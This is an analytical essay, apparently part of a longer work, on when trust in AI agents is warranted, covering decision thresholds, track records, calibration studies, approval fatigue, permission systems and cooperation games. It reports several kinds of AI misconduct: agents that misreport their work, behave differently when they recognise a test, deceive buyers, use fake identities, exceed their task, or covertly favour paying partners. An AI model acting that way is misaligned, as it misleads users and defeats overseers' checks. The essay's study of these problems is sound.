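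To test how much of people's trust in a system is warranted, researchers can measure that trust, change how well the system works, and measure trust again. The more trust changes with performance, the more of it was warranted. For example, they could replace the seller agent with a version that overlooks half of all cracks and let buyers consult their usual sources. A buyer who reads inspection reports should become warier, while a buyer who goes by the tone of the messages will notice nothing. Likewise, distrust is warranted when it results from a system's inability to keep the contract.

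Jacovi and colleagues give two formulations of warranted trust that are in tension. If trustworthiness must cause warranted trust, nobody can have warranted trust in an untrustworthy system. But they also say that trust is warranted if changing the system's capability would change the trust. Suppose the contract requires a correct description 95% of the time, and an agent that manages 90% narrowly passes a fair test. Had it managed only 50%, it would have failed, so the buyer's trust responds to the agent's capability even though the agent falls short of the contract. Under the second formulation, a reasonable but unlucky buyer can have warranted trust. This formulation is also closer to the idea of evidence that tracks trustworthiness.

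Counterparties pose a larger difficulty. Jacovi and colleagues deny that AI systems have real intentions and treat the developer's intentions as reflected in what the system can do. That works reasonably well for a diagnostic tool, but a seller agent may be able to describe a crack in the item it is selling and still be disposed not to disclose it.

### How much trust is enough

Whether trust is strong enough to act on depends on the stakes. Let *G* be what the trustor gains if the trustee performs, *L* what the trustor loses if it does not, and *p* the probability that it performs, given the trustor's evidence. Relying on the trustee is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and abstaining is worth nothing. Relying is therefore better than abstaining when

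*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

Now suppose the trustor can pay *c* for a check that always reveals the truth. It pays *c* in every case but goes ahead only if the news is good, so checking is worth *pG* − *c*. This beats abstaining when *p* is above *c*/*G*. Relying unchecked beats checking when

(1 − *p*)*L* < *c*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *c*/*L*.

The gain *G* no longer appears in this last condition because, when the trustee performs, the trustor receives it with or without the check. The check only protects the trustor from the loss.

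Take the bicycle shop whose agent buys from the same seller agent every week. Say it buys cheap used bicycles for resale, makes $10 on a sound one, loses $40 on a cracked one and pays $2 for an inspection. On average, each choice is then worth:

| Probability that the frame is sound | Abstain | Check first | Buy unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $0 | −$1.00 | −$35.00 |
| 0.50 | $0 | $3.00 | −$15.00 |
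| 0.90 | $0 | $7.00 | $5.00 |
| 0.98 | $0 | $7.80 | $9.00 |

The shop should decline to buy if *p* is below 0.2, inspect first if it is between 0.2 and 0.95, and buy without inspecting if it is above 0.95. If no inspection were available, the shop should buy whenever *p* is above 0.8. Between 0.8 and 0.95, the shop trusts the seller enough to buy on the seller's word but still does better to inspect, so sending a mechanic doesn't mean the shop expects to be cheated.

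Ana stands to gain $100 or lose $250, and a mechanic's inspection costs $30, so she should get the inspection if her level of trust is between 0.3 and 0.88. She needs less trust than the shop does to skip checking, because her inspection costs more relative to the loss it would prevent.

If the mechanic cost more than $8, inspecting would never be the shop's best choice. If the mechanic missed a quarter of all cracks, the range of trust in the seller over which inspecting is worthwhile would shrink to between 0.6 and about 0.93, so the shop would need to trust the seller more before dealing at all.

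Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, argue that a developer needs different evidence to let an agent commit a patch unreviewed than to accept the same patch after reading it, because nobody may notice a subtle mistake until the software fails in use. The severity of a potential failure matters more without review, and so does the agent's consistency, since it will make the next decision unsupervised too. The paper is conceptual and has no data, but the shop's thresholds illustrate how far apart the two standards can be. The shop will proceed with a 20% chance of success if it has a perfect check, but wants 95% to go without a check that is still available.

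The trustor can also reduce *L*, the loss from a failure, without changing *p*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of parents who buy extra insurance before lending their car to a teenager. Unlike close monitoring, the insurance does not undermine the trust. If the seller's owner agreed to bear $30 of every $40 loss, the shop could buy without checking at a *p* of 0.8 instead of 0.95.

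The rule counts a $40 loss as exactly four times as important as a $10 gain, which is reasonable for a shop that buys every week but too lenient for someone who cannot afford to lose the money. It also assumes that *p* does not depend on the decision to trust, though between people it sometimes does. A parent may lend a teenager the car partly in the hope that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible, which philosophers call therapeutic trust. This is unlikely to work with an AI agent unless something about the deal affects its later behavior.

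### From a record to a probability

A record of past deals is the most obvious source for *p*. Suppose that before the first deal the shop has no idea how reliable the seller is and regards every long-run success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *s* successes and *f* failures, it should weight each possible rate *q* by how well it fits the record, which means in proportion to *q*ˢ(1 − *q*)ᶠ. The weighted average of the possible rates is

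*p* = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2),

or successes plus one over trials plus two. This is the Beta rule, named after the family of probability distributions that these weights form. It works as if the shop had already seen one success and one failure before it started. A complete stranger gets 1/2, and a stranger with one good deal gets 2/3.

The shop therefore inspects bicycles from an unknown seller. After 18 clean deals, *p* is exactly 0.95 and the shop is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. A 19th clean deal raises *p* to 20/21, or about 0.952, and the shop can stop paying the mechanic. If one bicycle in the record was cracked, the shop needs 38 good ones before it can stop, because 37 give 38/40, which is only 0.95, and 38 give 39/41, or about 0.951. Each further cracked bicycle means the shop needs another 19 good ones.

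Everett and colleagues note that people quickly lose trust in an AI system when they see it perform incorrectly, especially on tasks they consider easy. Some of that loss may be justified, even when it seems like an overreaction. One cracked frame after 19 sound ones lowers the shop's estimate only from 0.952 to 0.909, but that is enough to bring the mechanic back.

After four cracked frames and no sound ones, *p* is 1/6, below the 0.2 needed to justify paying for an inspection. The shop stops dealing with the seller and so gets no further evidence, even if the owner reforms.

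The starting point can also reflect what the shop knows about the marketplace. If most sellers there are honest, the shop might begin as though it had seen nine successes and one failure instead of one of each. It would then need 11 clean deals, not 19, but its trust would depend partly on its reasons for thinking well of the marketplace rather than on the seller's record.

The arithmetic assumes that the deals are independent, so that each adds new information, that the seller's chance of performing stays the same, and that the past deals carried the same stakes as the next one, so that the seller faced the same temptation. The shop must also find out when a frame was cracked, or some of the deals it counts as clean may be failures. Jacovi and colleagues set similar conditions for relying on tests and deployment data: the data must represent the cases to come, the process behind them must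 not change much, and the measure must capture what the contract requires.

### Why the records of AI agents mislead

None of these assumptions is quite true of people, but a human seller usually changes slowly and can only be in one place. An AI agent's maker can replace the underlying model overnight and keep the agent's name, account and sales history, so the record describes an agent that no longer exists. The new version may well be better, but Manzini and colleagues point out that people who know an older version may underestimate what an update has added, including new ways to do harm. The shop can't tell how much, if anything, the old version's 38 clean deals show about the new one.

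The shop can discount the old record. If it counts each old deal as a quarter of a deal, 38 successes become 9.5 and *p* falls to about 0.91, so it inspects again for a while. But the fraction is a guess, and the shop can apply the discount only if it knows there was an update.

Carter argues that a competent trustor may take some things for granted without negligence. For example, a lender need not investigate whether the world's online banking systems are about to crash. Model updates would be hard to put in this category, because they are a routine part of software maintenance and can change the ability the buyer is counting on. A buyer with a lot at stake should therefore ask which version it is dealing with.

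Ten sellers may all use agents that run on the same model, so a weakness in how that model interprets photographs of frames could affect all ten. In the extreme case where the ten always succeed or fail together, ten clean deals in one day count as a single trial, and the Beta rule gives 2/3 instead of 11/12. The shop's average loss per bicycle would be unchanged, but buying from ten sellers would not protect it from losing $400 at once.

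The assumption of equal stakes fails most dangerously when the seller chooses the order of the deals. An owner could instruct the seller agent to be honest about every cheap bicycle and lie about the first one worth more than $3,000. However many cheap deals came first, the buyer could not distinguish this agent's record from an honest agent's. The buyer also needs more trust for the expensive deal. With $4,000 to lose and a $20 inspection, buying unchecked requires *p* above 0.995, which takes 199 clean deals under the Beta rule. Even 199 clean deals would not justify that trust if they were all small.

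This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Expensive purchases are often more complicated, and an agent that handles simple bicycles faultlessly may misread the battery report on an electric one. On Carter's account, a trustor is competent if it trusts reliably within normal bounds of risk. Failing when the trustee could gain enormously from betrayal doesn't show that the trustor lacks this competence. That seems fair to the trustor, but it also means that a trustor who chooses well with $40 at stake won't necessarily do so with $4,000.

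Tests could fill the gap, since an owner or a regulator can stage an expensive deal without anyone losing money, but a staged deal is evidence about real ones only if the agent behaves the same way in both. Jacovi and colleagues set the standard that an AI system should be able to pass an evaluation only if it is capable of keeping the contract. If an agent's model can recognise a test from its wording or unrealistic prices, and the agent then behaves differently, it can pass without meeting that standard. If it describes every frame honestly in tests but only 60% of frames honestly in real sales, a hundred passed tests would yield a *p* of 0.99, and another hundred would move the estimate further from the true rate. Deployment data avoid this problem because the deals are real, but nobody controls which situations come up, so the data may not include the rare expensive sale.

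### Grounds other than a record

When an agent's track record is sparse or suspect, a buyer can look at how the agent works. Jacovi and colleagues call trust gained this way intrinsic, as opposed to extrinsic trust, which is based on observed behaviour. Intrinsic trust requires the user to understand the system's true reasoning and find that it matches good reasoning in that field. For example, a loan officer could read a small decision tree and confirm that it ignores irrelevant details. Even a clear explanation doesn't help someone who doesn't know what good reasoning about the subject looks like. Kelly's *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* draws the same contrast between trust based on interpretability and trust based on functional validation.

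Ana is unlikely to understand how a language model works internally, and a fluent explanation of why her agent chose a bicycle may not describe what actually produced the choice. An expert could examine the agent for her, but then she has to trust the expert, who loses nothing if the bicycle is bad.

A user can more easily know what her agent cannot do than what it will do. If she never tells it her $450 limit, it cannot disclose the figure, and if it can pay only with a prepaid card holding $400, it cannot spend more. Such restrictions hold after an update, for every copy of the agent, and whether or not the agent thinks a deal is a test. They are probably the firmest grounds for trust available to an ordinary user, but they are narrow. The agent could still spend the whole $400 on a cracked frame.

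Whether trust is warranted also depends partly on incentives. Manzini and colleagues argue that justified trust in an AI assistant depends on the alignment and competence of both the assistant and its developer. In their example, a user thinks of an assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit them, but its designers have made it favour airlines and hotels that pay for access. Even if the assistant had a long record of smooth bookings, a user who knew how the developer earned its money would have reason to compare prices.

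A shop can calculate whether a seller has a financial reason to be honest. Suppose the owner makes $5 on each honest sale to the shop and could make an extra $40 by hiding a crack. If the shop would certainly discover the crack and never return, hiding it loses the owner money as long as the owner could otherwise expect more than eight further sales. Unlike the record, this reasoning also helps the shop predict when trouble is likely, such as when the owner is about to close the business or when one deal is worth far more than the rest. Its weakness is that incentives act on the owner, so they may lead the owner to buy a better agent but don't prevent errors that the owner doesn't know the agent is making.

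The final ground for trust is knowing who is responsible for the agent. Manzini and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research and so for a developer of AI assistants, want evidence of how the developer designed the assistant, how the organisation conducts itself, and how outside bodies oversee both. They concede that such documentation signals trustworthiness but does not prove it. They also observe that several companies may be involved in a single product, which makes it harder to say whose conduct the evidence should be about. Jacovi and colleagues exclude trust in the developer from their account because they consider it trust between people, which their causal definition of warrant was not designed to cover.

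The distinction matters less for the decision rule. If a firm must compensate buyers for cracked frames, *L* is lower, and the firm has a financial reason to raise *p*. The shop could then buy from an agent with no record, provided it trusts the firm to pay.

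## Misplaced trust in people who rely on AI agents

The bicycle shop that counts clean deals and compares *p* with a threshold is an idealised trustor. Few people keep such a record of an AI agent, and they often rely instead on signs that have little to do with how well it works. They misplace trust when they trust an agent more or less than it deserves, trust it for the wrong task, or mistake it for a different agent. Careful people can misplace trust too, as when a seller starts hiding cracks after forty honest sales. But many of the mistakes are regular enough for researchers to reproduce in experiments.

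### Ways of misplacing trust

Over-trust is the most familiar case. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked employees of a large technology firm to have an agent put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart. One participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed all three items as added, but only two were in the cart.

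Under-trust is harder to notice. Suppose the shop uses an agent that judges frames from photographs and has judged 199 out of 200 correctly. If the shop reacts to the one mistake by sending a mechanic to check every bicycle from then on, it pays $2 per bicycle to avoid an expected loss of about 40 cents.

People also trust a capable agent with tasks it does badly. In the pizza experiment, the agent completed the order in eight of nine attempts. When participants asked the same agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, it gave a wrong answer in ten of twelve attempts. Someone who had judged the agent by the pizza order would have had no warning of these errors. According to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, people form beliefs about what a language model can do much as they would about a friend, whom they might expect to write good sentences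 because the friend is fussy about grammar.

Ana might take the seller agent's competence as a sign that it is acting in her interest. If it correctly answers her questions about tyre sizes and gear ratios, she may also believe it when it calls $400 a fair price, even though the seller gains from a high price.

People can also misplace trust by mistaking who they are dealing with. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent had used fake identities with a software maintainer, who rejected its code. A maintainer who accepts code because it seems to come from a respected programmer may be right to trust the programmer but wrong about who sent it.

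Finally, people can keep trusting an agent after their reasons for trusting it no longer apply. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lets developers write standing rules that stop it from asking permission. A developer tired of approving a harmless test script might allow every command that starts with "python", thinking only of that script. The rule still applies a month later when the agent is working on a customer database. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 43% of active command-line users had rules about this broad in June 2026.

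### Calibration, resolution and specificity

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See proposed three measures of how well trust fits a system. Calibration is the match between trust and trustworthiness. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If an agent gets much worse and its user's trust barely changes, resolution is low. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions and times. A user whose trust has high functional specificity might trust an agent to order a pizza but doubt its arithmetic. Trust with high temporal specificity changes when the agent's capability changes, for instance after an update.

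Over-trust and under-trust are failures of calibration, while the aquarium passes and the forgotten rule involve failures of specificity. Problems of loyalty and identity don't fit easily into any of Lee and See's three categories. Lee and See were writing about automation such as autopilots and plant controls, which doesn't normally bargain against its user or pretend to be another machine.

Good calibration can hide poor resolution. Suppose an agent tells a bicycle shop that 100 bicycles have sound frames, and 80 of them do. The shop's three buyers each correctly believe that 80% of the reports are right. Each would buy 80 of the bicycles on the agent's word and have a mechanic inspect the other 20.

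| How the buyer chooses what to inspect | Sound, bought unchecked | Cracked, bought unchecked | Sound, inspected | Cracked, inspected | Loss at $40 per cracked bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the doubtful reports | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | $0 |
| Picks at random | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | $640 |
| Inspects when the report is short | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | $800 |

All three buyers rely on the agent at a rate equal to its accuracy, so a survey of how often they trust it would show no difference between them. The buyer who inspects when reports are short does worst because this agent happens to write long reports on the frames it gets wrong. A buyer who cannot tell good reports from bad should not rely on the agent at a rate that matches its average accuracy. When *p* is 0.8, the shop does better if that buyer inspects all 100 bicycles.

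The National Academies committee cites several experiments in which calibrated trust was not enough for people and machines to perform well together. It also reports that calibration makes no difference when the person and the machine succeed and fail on much the same cases. For example, a buyer who misses the same hairline cracks as the agent gains nothing by knowing when to take over.

### What models know and what users think they know

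In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judge a language model's answers. They first recorded the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its answer. Participants then saw the question, the answer and the model's explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. In the main experiments, 301 participants each judged the answers to 40 questions. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

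To measure calibration, Steyvers and colleagues sorted the estimates into bands by confidence. If participants gave about 90% to a group of answers and only 60% of those answers were right, the gap for that band was 0.3. The calibration error is the average gap across all bands, weighted by the number of answers in each. It was much larger for participants than for the models, mainly because of participants' overconfidence in the case of the multiple-choice questions.

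They measured discrimination, which is close to Lee and See's resolution, with the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but the participants scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. In an announcement by UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers called this "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

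These models are all old now, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on such questions. That should make people's general confidence in them more accurate, but it does not by itself help a reader identify the answers that are still wrong. Most participants also knew little about the subjects of the exam questions, so they had to judge the answers almost entirely by the explanations. People who delegate work they could not do themselves are in the same position.

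### Why the signals mislead

Part of the gap comes from how the models write. In further experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and how certain it sounded. Participants were more confident after long explanations than after short ones, and least confident when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was. But the extra text didn't help them spot errors. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

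Readers who can't assess an answer's content probably judge it by signs that usually accompany knowledge, such as fluency and detail. These are some evidence of knowledge in people, who tend to hesitate or keep their answers short when they don't know a subject. Language models write fluently whether they are right or wrong, so their fluency is much weaker evidence, but it still raises readers' confidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy. It also cites evidence that users put more trust in models that flatter their views than in less agreeable ones.

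Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions and disregard evidence against them. A person may follow a wrong suggestion (an error of commission) or miss a problem because the system raised no alarm (an error of omission). In one experiment, every pilot who received a false alert to shut off an engine did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would only have reduced the engine's power.

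When an agent does the work, the bias can build up in stages. A developer who has delegated a task has not seen the details, and the agent's report that it has finished gives them a conclusion before they have looked at the code independently. The developer then checks that conclusion using whatever is easily available, often the agent's own summary or automatic test results. These tend to confirm it, since an agent that has misunderstood a task may write tests with the same misunderstanding. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found developers treating test results as guarantees that code was correct. In the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

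*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on when such checking fails. Thirty-six people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, had a defect that made the checks fail visibly in others, and had a defect that passed the checks in the rest. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when they were highly confident. Many had checked the code, but only in generic ways that could not expose the defect. Others saw evidence of the defect and misread it.

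A run of successes makes people less vigilant. Each success makes the next check seem less useful, but checking still takes just as long. One of 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before the experiment said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Checking less after a good record is partly sensible, but a person who stops checking no longer finds out about failures.

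Suppose a developer closely checks an agent's first 20 tasks, finds one mistake, and uses the Beta rule to estimate its reliability at 20/22, or about 0.91. The developer then stops checking. In the next 100 tasks, the agent makes five mistakes. Because the mistakes are silent and unchecked, the developer counts them as successes. The developer's estimate rises to 120/122, or about 0.98, while the true record would give 115/122, or about 0.94.

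Visible errors reduce trust. Another interviewee had been accepting an AI system's output until it cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it". Operators of automated systems tend to regain trust slowly after a first failure, and some stop using the system altogether, even when it makes fewer mistakes than they do. They then get no evidence that could correct their reaction. Because people react to the errors they can see, an agent that makes small, obvious mistakes may lose its users, while one whose serious mistakes go unnoticed may keep them.

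### How people supervise agents that act

Most of the early experiments tested AI systems that advise people, who then make the decision. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 of them and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. This is a demanding comparison, because a doctor whose accuracy rises from 70% to 80% with help from an AI still does worse than the AI if it scores 90% alone. But the result does mean that people often failed to follow the AI only where its judgement was better than theirs.

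Research since then has turned to agents that act. A person can simply ignore advice, but an agent with permission to act will carry on unless someone stops it. Many coding agents therefore ask the user for approval before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests.

If nearly every command is safe, a careful reader would approve nearly every one, so that number alone does not show over-trust. Researchers can tell careful reading from habit only by including a request that a careful reader would refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it.

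The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not damage anything of their own, so developers might be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change that removes most of the requests. Even so, the rate is so low that carelessness about somebody else's files seems unlikely to fully explain it.

Developers describe themselves as more attentive. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skimmed them and 20.6% that they approved by default. 76.6% said they took more care with requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. The researchers could not compare these answers with behaviour, and people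 who rarely read requests may not realise how much they miss.

Even a careful user can miss the danger in some approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review contributed to 105 of these incidents. In 80 cases the user had approved the action automatically, often by switching on a mode that allows everything. In 31 the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often review prevents harm.

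People who don't work in software face the same decisions with less knowledge to base them on. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 such people supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action. A second decided only on actions that an AI model had flagged, which included all seven that went beyond the task. People in the third group first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, each set to "allow", "ask" or "never".

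| | Decided on every action | Model flagged actions | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excessive actions approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they still had to make most decisions when the agent was about to act, and they usually said yes. All three groups still reported a strong sense of control.

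Not every approval was a mistake. A participant may have wanted the lounge pass, and 30 of the 34 people who decided on every action let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which seems harmless. The approval rates overstate the difference between the groups, because rules set to "never" had already removed some of the actions that strict participants would have refused. The blocking rates include those actions, and the people who decided every time still did better on that measure. But Yan had to recruit extra participants for the rules-only group, so assignment was not fully random.

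### Warranted trust or fatigue

As users gain experience, they give agents more freedom. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports figures from an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it more than 40% of the time. Anthropic called this "a steady accumulation of trust", in a passage that The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces. Another possible explanation in the passage is that users are adjusting a cautious default setting to suit their preference for more independence.

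Some evidence suggests that the growing trust is warranted. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks inside Anthropic doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Calibrated trust should grow as an agent improves. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, particularly when something seems unusual. jc-aiwiki reports a rise from 5% to about 9%. These users may have switched from approving every step to supervising the agent more generally.

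The interruption rate could rise with automatic approval even if users were no better at noticing trouble. A user who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing, but with automatic approval the only way to stop it is to interrupt. To find out whether users had become better at noticing trouble, someone would have to compare the actions they interrupted with the ones that needed interrupting.

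Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In the experiment with paid testers, the share who caught the dangerous command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop is consistent with fatigue, but testers may also have read less because each harmless request was evidence that the agent was safe. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been faster clickers from the start.

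It can even be reasonable for a developer to approve a request unread, just as the shop can skip an inspection when a cracked frame is unlikely enough. But the likelihood of a bad command depends on what the agent is asking for, which the developer can't know without reading at least part of the request.

The clearest evidence against general trust is that the same users, according to Anthropic, reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of its requests for permission. If they approved requests because they trusted the agent's judgement, they would probably also approve most of its plans without much scrutiny. Some users no doubt reject a plan only because they have a better idea. Still, the contrast suggests that people examine an agent's work when they can usefully judge it, and stop when the questions are frequent and hard to interpret.

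A third of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied had become less careful about permission requests over time, and one interviewee complained of having to click something every 10 seconds. But 57.0% said they were more likely to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted, and 82.2% said the same when the agent worked in an isolated environment, where a mistake could do little harm. An approval rate counts approvals given for all of these reasons, so a permission system that learns from past approvals may be learning partly from those a user gave because they were tired.

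### What the remedies achieve

One remedy is for the model to state how sure it is. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect by selecting the judgements in which the wording of the explanation matched the model's confidence. When doubtful answers came with "I am not sure", participants were better calibrated and better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Participants had no good alternative to an answer they doubted. The bicycle shop does, because it can use a warning to decide where to send the mechanic.

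An agent's stated uncertainty can also be no more reliable than the confidence signal behind it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that models' confidence signals mostly reach an AUC of 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, a model with a 25% error rate can lower it to 5% by declining to answer when it is unsure, but only if it also withholds more than half of its correct answers. Out of 100 answers, it would withhold about 23 of the 25 wrong ones and at least 38 of the 75 right ones.

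Explanations of what an agent did have had mixed effects. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three summaries of an agent's work with 12 people, who found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary that listed the task's requirements. They then built an interface that showed the requirements and the assumptions the agent had made, and tested it with another 12 people. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy rose by only 0.18, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. These effect sizes are uncertain because there were so few participants. If the increase in confidence is real, the interface makes the errors that people miss harder to correct.

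Another approach is to make people stop and think. Dissanayake and colleagues mention "cognitive forcing functions", features that push users to engage with a problem before or while they receive help from an AI system, but did not test any. Permission requests also force users to pause, and their effects are known. They helped Anthropic's testers little, and helped less the more often they appeared. In Yan's experiment, they blocked about 60% of the excessive actions. These results are compatible because Yan's participants saw 18 requests, described in plain language, and had been told the day's task, while the testers had to notice one bad command in a stream of technical ones.

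Supervision also helped people in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), an experiment on web pages designed to manipulate visitors, for instance through hidden terms or preselected options. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent, mainly because they were strict and often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms. They also concentrated on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

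Anthropic's remedy is to ask people less often. Its "auto mode" passes each action to a classifier, which blocks those that seem destructive or irreversible. The classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had been given. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it had let through. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier blocks safe ones.

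Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures are harder to interpret because users choose the mode themselves and may choose differently for risky work.

A developer in auto mode no longer has to judge each command but has to trust a classifier to do it, and gets no warning when the classifier fails to block a command it should have. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Developers who use auto mode will have had less practice at such reviews, a problem that researchers have long called one of the ironies of automation.

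## How people treat AI agents as partners and opponents

When Ana questions a seller agent herself, she has to judge what it tells her and decide how to treat it. She could promise to collect the bicycle on Saturday and not turn up, or invent a lower offer from another seller. What she does depends partly on whether she trusts the agent to deal fairly, and partly on whether she is trustworthy enough to deal fairly with it if it does.

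People may defect against an AI because they distrust it or because they want to exploit it, and a cooperation rate doesn't distinguish between these motives. Suppose half the players in a prisoner's dilemma defect against an AI. Evidence that the AI cooperates should reassure players who fear that it will defect, but players who already expect it to cooperate and want the extra points will only be more certain that they can take advantage of it.

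Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, kept the two apart by asking players what they expected their partner to do as well as what they chose themselves. There are four combinations:

| | Expects the partner to cooperate | Expects the partner to defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | Cooperation for mutual benefit | Unconditional or irrational cooperation |
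| **Defects** | Exploitation | Mutual defection |

Players who defect when they expect their partner to defect may be protecting themselves, or they may have meant to defect anyway. Exploitation is easier to identify, because a player who defects while expecting cooperation has no need for self-protection.

### From hidden machines to known ones

Before language models, it was hard to get a program to cooperate with people. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) compared 25 algorithms for playing repeated games. The best, S++, did well with other programs but did not consistently establish cooperation with people. The researchers suspected that this was because S++ could not exchange messages, so they built S#, a version that could.

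The S# algorithm chooses from a set of strategies. It estimates the highest payoff each could bring and drops those that fall below its target, which is the average payoff it estimates it can achieve. Among the rest, it favours strategies that fit its partner's latest proposal. It then picks one, announces its plan in stock phrases, follows the strategy for several rounds and adjusts its target based on the results. Because its messages are generated from the strategy it is about to follow, it usually does what it has announced.

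In the last of three studies, 66 volunteers played the prisoner's dilemma and two other repeated games with each other and with the algorithm S#, without seeing who their partner was. Without messages, neither pairs of people nor mixed pairs cooperated often. Messages doubled mutual cooperation in both. Two copies of S# cooperated even more. Crandall and colleagues attribute their advantage over pairs of people to the fact that many people abandoned cooperation that was working, which almost always left them worse off, and a sizable share broke promises.

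The experiment showed that a program, S#, could win people's cooperation through what it said and did. But many participants could not tell S# from a person, so the experiment did not show whether people would cooperate with a partner they knew to be a program.

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, tested how believing that a partner is a bot affects cooperation. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot, and the researchers told them the truth or a lie about which it was, according to a review of the field, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026). This design separates the effect of how the partner plays from the effect of what participants think it is. The bots were better than people at getting others to cooperate,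 but disclosing that they were bots removed the advantage.

People often cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial, a pattern researchers call the machine penalty. Yasseri and colleagues take it as a sign that people can respond to a machine's actions without feeling obliged to return its cooperation. The 2019 result fits that interpretation, but low expectations could also explain it. A player who expects a bot to defect may defect first. If the bot then retaliates, the player's expectation seems to be confirmed, and the player never learns that the bot would have cooperated.

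In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Jurgis Karpus and colleagues found that participants expected AI agents to cooperate, but were more willing to exploit a cooperative AI than a cooperative person. According to Yasseri and colleagues, people also report less guilt about exploiting machines.

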